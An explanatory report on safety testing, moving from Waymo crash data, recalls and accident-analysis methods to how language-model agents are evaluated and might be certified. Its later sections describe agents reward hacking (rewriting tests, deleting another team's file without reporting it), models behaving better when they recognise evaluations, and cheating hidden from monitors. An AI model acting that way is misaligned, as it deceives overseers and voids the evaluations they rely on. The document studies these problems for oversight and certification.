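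Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed comparison, and the company supplies the mileage. But the crash reports are public, false reports can bring penalties, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. In a comment Waymo published (2026), Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, said the consistency across cities supports the conclusions. Quartz reports that critics still want more independent evaluations.

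Independent analysts may well change the exact figure, but the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. The evidence doesn't cover freeways or snow, and it combines many versions of the software, so millions of miles driven on older versions could obscure the effect of a dangerous recent update.

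The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few to tell whether a lower count reflects safer driving or chance. Waymo's totals also include crashes that its cars could hardly have prevented. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died.

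### Failures without a crash

A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may lead to someone's death without hitting anything. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with its crews. Crash statistics do not include these cases, or the Waymo cars that stopped at junctions during the city's power cut in 2025. UN Regulation No. 185 will require manufacturers to report some such events, but the United States does not apply it.

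### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. The company explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The feature that moves cars out of the way had not caused this problem before the update. The car would still have passed a test that ended once it stopped.

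The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. Waymo decided on 2 December to call the fix a recall.

Waymo believed its software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November, after the update.

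Another followed on 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Fixing one cause of this failure mode had left at least one other, human error in remote assistance.

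In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix could still have lowered the rate of incidents, since the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 15 in the next 40 weeks, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%.

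*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the public filing does not show the total, so nobody outside can do this calculation with real figures. It also reports Waymo's reply that its cars have had no citations since March, but a car is cited only if someone catches it. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, while a bus without them may leave no record. The fix was clearly incomplete, but how much it helped is unknown.

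### The freeway suspension

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. Its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, including seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, according to The Washington Times (2026). Because the cars shared the same software, those seven incidents are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

Waymo paused its freeway rides and updated its cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 5 November, after rides had resumed, three cars entered another closure, on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere, according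 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed-lane problem and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. Incidents like this do not affect Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers, because that comparison counts only crashes with injuries and excludes freeways. The DMV had good reason to act without waiting for a crash, because a car travelling at speed among road workers endangers them even if it hits nobody.

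### One cause or many?

A *root cause analysis* explains an accident by working backwards from it and repeatedly asking why. For the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, an analyst might reason that the car hit a pedestrian because nobody braked in time, that nobody braked because the operator wasn't watching the road, and that the operator wasn't watching because she was looking at her phone. If the analyst stops there, the obvious remedy is a more attentive operator.

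The legal outcome was similar. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Investigators use systemic methods to find out why each safeguard failed to prevent the accident. AcciMap, which the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, arranges contributing factors in levels, from equipment up to government, and shows the links between them. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Nancy Leveson's counterpart to STPA for accidents that have already happened. The analyst draws the control structure, then asks what each controller did, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

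The NTSB's findings on the Uber crash fit this structure well:

| Controller | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering and brakes | It discarded the woman's track whenever her label changed, and delayed braking. |
| Operator | Could override the software | She was looking at her phone. |
| Uber's test division | The software, the cars and the operators | It cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked video of its operators, and had no adequate way to keep them alert. |
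| State of Arizona | Testing on its roads | Its oversight of the tests was insufficient. |
| NHTSA | National rules and guidance | Its guidance included no way to evaluate a driving system. |

CAST is most useful for explaining decisions that look foolish afterwards. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes might have received conflicting commands. But switching it off removed a safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's software or on the operator. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

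The root cause analysis isn't wrong, but it leads to a weak remedy. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, so a replacement operator might have done the same. Remedies based on the table, such as a second operator or working backup brakes, would not rely on one person's attention.

Systemic analysis has its own weakness, because almost anything can count as a contributing factor. The NTSB compromises by naming one probable cause and listing other factors beneath it, but news reports and courts can easily take the probable cause as the whole explanation.

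### Do different analysts find the same causes?

*Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system* (Olsen and Shorrock, 2010) tested a scheme that the Australian Defence Force used to classify the causes of air traffic incidents. Analysts often chose different causes for the same incident, even when the researchers compared only broad categories. Some analysts classified incidents again months later, and their agreement with their earlier answers was also low.

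Systemic methods leave even more to judgement. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2019) compared four published analyses of the sinking of the Sewol ferry, which killed more than 300 people off South Korea in 2014. Two teams used AcciMap and two used Leveson's approach. Their findings overlapped but differed, even between teams using the same method. Four analyses of one accident are too few to show which method is more consistent.

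Disagreement about causes matters less if investigators are looking for ways to prevent the next accident, because two incomplete lists of causes can suggest more remedies than one. It matters a great deal if a court or regulator uses a single list to assign blame. A company can check whether a remedy works without settling that disagreement. Waymo, for example, could publish how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed.

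## Can language models and AI agents be tested and certified in the same way?

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a database, so it can act as well as write. Companies already let agents change software, manage databases and deal with customers, and they want to know how often an agent will make a serious mistake.

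A self-driving car has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, and its maker can keep it off snowy roads. An airline that uses an agent to change bookings and pay refunds can limit what the agent has access to, but customers can still write to it in any language about any problem. The developer of the underlying model knows even less about the conditions it will be used in, because the same model may also be drafting contracts and fixing a bank's code.

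Testers also lack a full specification of correct behaviour. They can check whether a refund is the correct amount, but "help the customer within company policy" is as hard to verify as "drive safely near pedestrians". Two experienced supervisors might disagree about whether to waive a fee for someone travelling to a funeral.

The agent's behaviour can also change from one run to the next, because developers normally let a language model pick its words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Computers round numbers, so results can vary slightly with the order of the calculations, which can depend on how busy the servers are. A tiny difference may change one word, and then everything the agent does afterwards. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence about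 an agent than about an ordinary program.

### One success or eight in a row

Most published scores are averages. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tries sounds dependable, but if the tries are independent, the chance that eight in a row all succeed is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

The chance that at least one of the eight tries succeeds is very close to 100%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries *pass@k*, and the chance that all k succeed *pass^k*. Pass@k is useful if there is a way to pick out the good answer, for example when a computer checks a mathematical proof. An airline paying refunds needs pass^k because it has to get every refund right.

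The 78% figure assumes that each try succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the agent always handles 97 of 100 kinds of request correctly and always fails on the other three. Its average success rate is still 97%, but so is the chance that it succeeds on all eight tries at a randomly chosen kind of request. The airline would much prefer this agent, because its staff could handle the three kinds that fail. Testers can tell the two agents apart only by running the same tasks repeatedly.

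In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four, each made up of an original question and close variants of it.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%), equivalent to failing about 19 of the 136 families. Yet for every family, each of the five could produce a right answer at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than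 with text.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam is good evidence that a high average can hide inconsistency, but a buyer can't use it to work out how often an agent will misread an invoice.

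It also tests single answers without tools. An agent's job usually has several steps, and the calculation for repeated tries applies to steps as well. If each of eight steps succeeds 97% of the time, all eight succeed 78% of the time, unless the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

### Measures borrowed from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues studied how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry treat reliability, and used what they found to define 12 measures for agents, in four groups.

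*Consistency* covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. For results, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the researchers wanted to separate consistency from ability. The consistency score should therefore not be read alone.

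*Robustness* compares the agent's success rate under difficult conditions with its normal rate. The researchers injected faults, such as failed logins and broken tools, with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

*Predictability* concerns the agent's stated confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The researchers therefore also measured how often a success had a higher confidence score than a failure.

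*Safety* combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the violation is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 1%. Like the risk priority number, this score can rank frequent minor failures as worse than rare severe ones. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this problem by keeping safety out of the overall reliability score and treating any fall in safety as a separate constraint.

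They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and reasoning in several steps, and τ-bench, where the agent handles customer service for an airline. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they still gave inconsistent results. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

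The agents handled broken tools well but often had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently, which an engineer might not expect. Customers word requests in many ways, so a test with one fixed wording would make an agent look better than it is. The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and it used a language model to judge the safety violations. Its newest models are also older than the best ones available now. The airline test is large enough to compare models but far too small to certify one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, which left 26 usable tasks and, at five runs each, 130 runs. Even if an agent completed all of them without a violation and the runs were independent, the rule of three would support only a claim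 that it breaks a rule in fewer than 2.3% of cases.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, also covers how well an agent can recover from a mistake and how well people can control it. According to the overview, the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks and the judge. Certification based on a ranking would therefore require a fixed set of tasks and a fixed judge.

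### Which errors matter?

Most language tests count every mistake equally. In air traffic control, a system can drop "good morning" from a pilot's message without harm, but mishearing the runway could contribute to a collision.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of information in an instruction. The researchers turned these ratings into weights, so that missing a critical item lowers a model's score more. They then compared several scoring methods with controllers' separate ratings of how acceptable the outputs were. The consequence-weighted score matched those ratings best, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the variation in the controllers' ratings remains unexplained.

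*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) breaks the task into four levels, from identifying the speaker to scoring the resulting action by its consequences. Engineers can then see at which level a dangerous error began.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* acknowledges that the weights reflect expert opinion about importance, not accident probabilities, so a model's score can't be converted into expected collisions. The method also relies on a profession with standard phrases and strict procedures. Forty controllers can agree fairly well about what matters in a landing clearance, but no equivalent group exists for everything people ask a general-purpose agent to do.

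### How often do agents cheat?

An agent can also appear to succeed when it has failed. If a programmer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, the agent may rewrite the test instead of repairing the program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, after the training method that rewards models for good results.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and did not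 report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the gaps near the top are less certain because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

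Testers also have to detect cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses another language model to read through what an agent did. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. A model that hides its cheating well would get a better score than one that cheats openly, and the score alone would not show that concealment caused the difference.

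### How teams of agents fail

Developers often divide a job among several agents, so that one plans, one does the work and one checks it. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of the ways such teams fail. They read records of agents at work and grouped what went wrong into 14 failure modes. The examples below are invented.

| Group | Failure modes | Example from an airline |
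|---|---|---|
| System design | 5 | An agent keeps searching for flights because nobody told it when to stop. |
| Coordination between agents | 6 | The planning agent ignores a message that the flight is full. |
| Checking the result | 3 | The checking agent approves a refund to the wrong card. |

A list like this is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between their expert annotators with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

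κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The experts' agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.88. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, they agreed 94% of the time. Analysts who classified air traffic incidents for the Australian Defence Force agreed much less. But the experts had first discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, so newcomers with only the written list might agree less often. The full collection has 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). A language model labelled them, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

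Other researchers have used the list to find out which failure modes matter most. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to agents that investigate problems in computer systems. The biggest difference between failed and successful runs was how often the agent accepted a wrong result, a mistake called incorrect verification. With one model, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With another, it happened in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Better checking is therefore a sensible place to start, but finding this mistake in a record doesn't prove that the run failed, because half of the second model's successful runs also contained it.

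*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone will not remove all 14 failure modes, because a badly organised team can fail even if every member is capable. This fits the accidents in which every part followed its specification.

The list of failure modes depends on how the agents are organised. Cemri and colleagues found 14 in teams that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 modes, including the loss of the shared conversation history, have no counterpart in these systems, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job. A standard that required developers to test these systems for the original 14 would include three modes that don't apply and miss the new ones.

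### What do the testing standards settle?

Three efforts to standardise tests of language models take different approaches. The American standards agency NIST advises on how to run a test, ISO and IEC describe how to organise testing, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplies a test that produces grades.

| Document | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
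| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, with comments due by 31 March 2026 | Voluntary practices for running and reporting automated benchmarks | Which failure rate is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published in November 2025 | How to apply existing software testing standards to AI, according to risk | Which risks matter and what counts as a pass |
| AILuminate | First full version released in December 2024 | The questions, the method of judging answers and the grades | Whether the results apply to a particular use |

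*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a NIST draft, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". If two companies test the same model with different instructions, tools and numbers of tries, they can get different scores. Good reporting at least lets a reader see why. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which describes statistical models that often measure the uncertainty in a benchmark score more precisely. NIST tried these methods on 22 language models.

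Agents fit this guidance less well. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reported the findings on agent reliability to NIST. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out three of the things a certifier would most need: agent evaluations, the interpretation of results, and *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

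The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to be broader. Part 2 applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). In January 2026, Part 3, on verification and validation, was a draft, and Part 7, on red teaming, was under development (SGS, *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026). A proposed Part 8 would cover systems that answer written prompts with text, including how to analyse and interpret the results (BSI, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*). Part 8 would fill one of the gaps if the committees agree on it.

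AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, comes closest to setting a pass mark. It gives a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the answers that break its rules. The grades run from "poor" to "excellent". Most of them compare the model with a reference system, so "good" means the model breaks the rules about as often as the reference does. The top grade instead requires fewer than one violation in 1,000 answers. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

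The original AILuminate test uses single prompts and scores only the text of the answer. An airline could choose a model with an excellent grade and its agent could still refund the wrong passenger, because no prompt in the test involves a refund.

NIST has also started testing models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

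### When the model recognises the test

Language models can detect when they are being tested, because test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. Nobody planned this ability, whereas Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

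Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs without breaking a rule. By the rule of three, testers could claim with 95% confidence that it breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 runs. But if the agent behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of the runs, only the other 120 resemble real use. With the same confidence, testers could then claim only that the rate is below 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the original limit.

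AISI's finding doesn't establish that this happened. The possibility of a test can come up in a model's reasoning and be dismissed without changing its behaviour. Testers need to know whether the behaviour changes, and in which direction.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, focusing on what agents do when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially. Stating the correct purpose shifted them in one direction, and stating an incorrect purpose shifted them in the other.

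Agents could be testing poorly because they guess the test's purpose wrong. For example, an agent that thinks the test measures persistence might work around a restriction it would respect in a real job. The biggest gaps appeared in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI, which has the real-use data an outside tester would need to repeat the comparison.

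*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, found a more worrying change. peralice gave models a task that invited cheating, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test is for, so the result may be more consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears.

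If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it recognises a test, its 4.1% in Gray Swan's table could be too low, though nobody has shown that it is. Apparent progress between models is uncertain for the same reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

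The error in test results can go either way, as it can with driving simulators, so testers can't simply add a safety margin. Engineers can check a simulator by repeating its runs on a real track. Similarly, developers can check an agent's test results against its behaviour in real use, which OpenAI says it is starting to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But monitoring finds a failure only once it has begun, and AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

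### Safety cases for the most capable models

Since tests can't settle the matter, some developers of the most capable models now also publish an argument, much as oil platform operators do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely".

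The second of those claims rests on four narrower ones. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment tests. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately bad training, and separately based on its review of how it trained these models. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons for it, which is justified if the reasons are reasonably independent. But a model that recognised tests could distort both the current results and the experience with earlier models, which would be a common-cause failure in the argument. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

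METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. This was their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

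They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These doubts matter for the next model because an argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker with every improvement, even if the safeguards stay the same.

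METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Since then, outside assessors have gained more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

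Early results show the value and limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone without this access could hardly have reached that judgement. But in METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers still have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

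Bank examiners work for a public authority that can force a bank to change its practices. METR has no such power over the developers, who gave it access voluntarily. It also assesses both companies, so if it overlooks something at one because of its methods, it will probably overlook the same thing at the other.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. An auditor can readily check whether a developer followed its framework, but auditors have no agreed standard for judging whether the framework is adequate.

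### Should anyone certify agents yet?

The best argument for starting certification now is that people already make decisions based on evaluation results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that these results are increasingly used for credentials, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to cover evaluation for certification. Without a certificate, an airline choosing an agent has to rely on the seller's own average score. Even a modest certificate could require repeated runs, tests with reworded instructions and a separate count of severe errors.

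Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, with higher levels for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may be a good assistant if a person checks everything it does, but it would be unacceptable if its mistakes went straight to customers.

The case for delaying certification is that the measurements are not good enough to support a pass mark. Nearly half the tasks in a widely used airline test contained errors, rankings can change with the judge, and nobody knows how well recognised tests predict behaviour in use. Certification would also increase two risks that Rabanser and colleagues warn about: developers could improve their reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early.

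These objections are weaker against certifying one agent for one job than against certifying a general-purpose model. The airline can draw test cases from its own customers' requests, which gives it something close to an operational design domain. It can also use ordinary code to check the agent's refunds before they are paid, blocking any that are larger than the fare or go to a card that didn't pay for the ticket, much as a simple monitor can limit how far a battery charges.

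To claim that fewer than one request in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment, the airline would need 3,000 representative requests with no wrong payments. An agent that is right 97% of the time would make about 90 mistakes in those requests, so the airline could realistically make the claim only about mistakes that get past the checks. The certificate should therefore cover the agent and the checks together.

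A certificate should name the version of the model it covers, because the supplier may replace that version within months. A change plan like the ones the FDA approves for medical software could set out which tests a new version must pass before an agent uses it to handle refunds. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything users will ask a general-purpose model, so a certifier could vouch only for the developer's procedures or for the results of particular tests.
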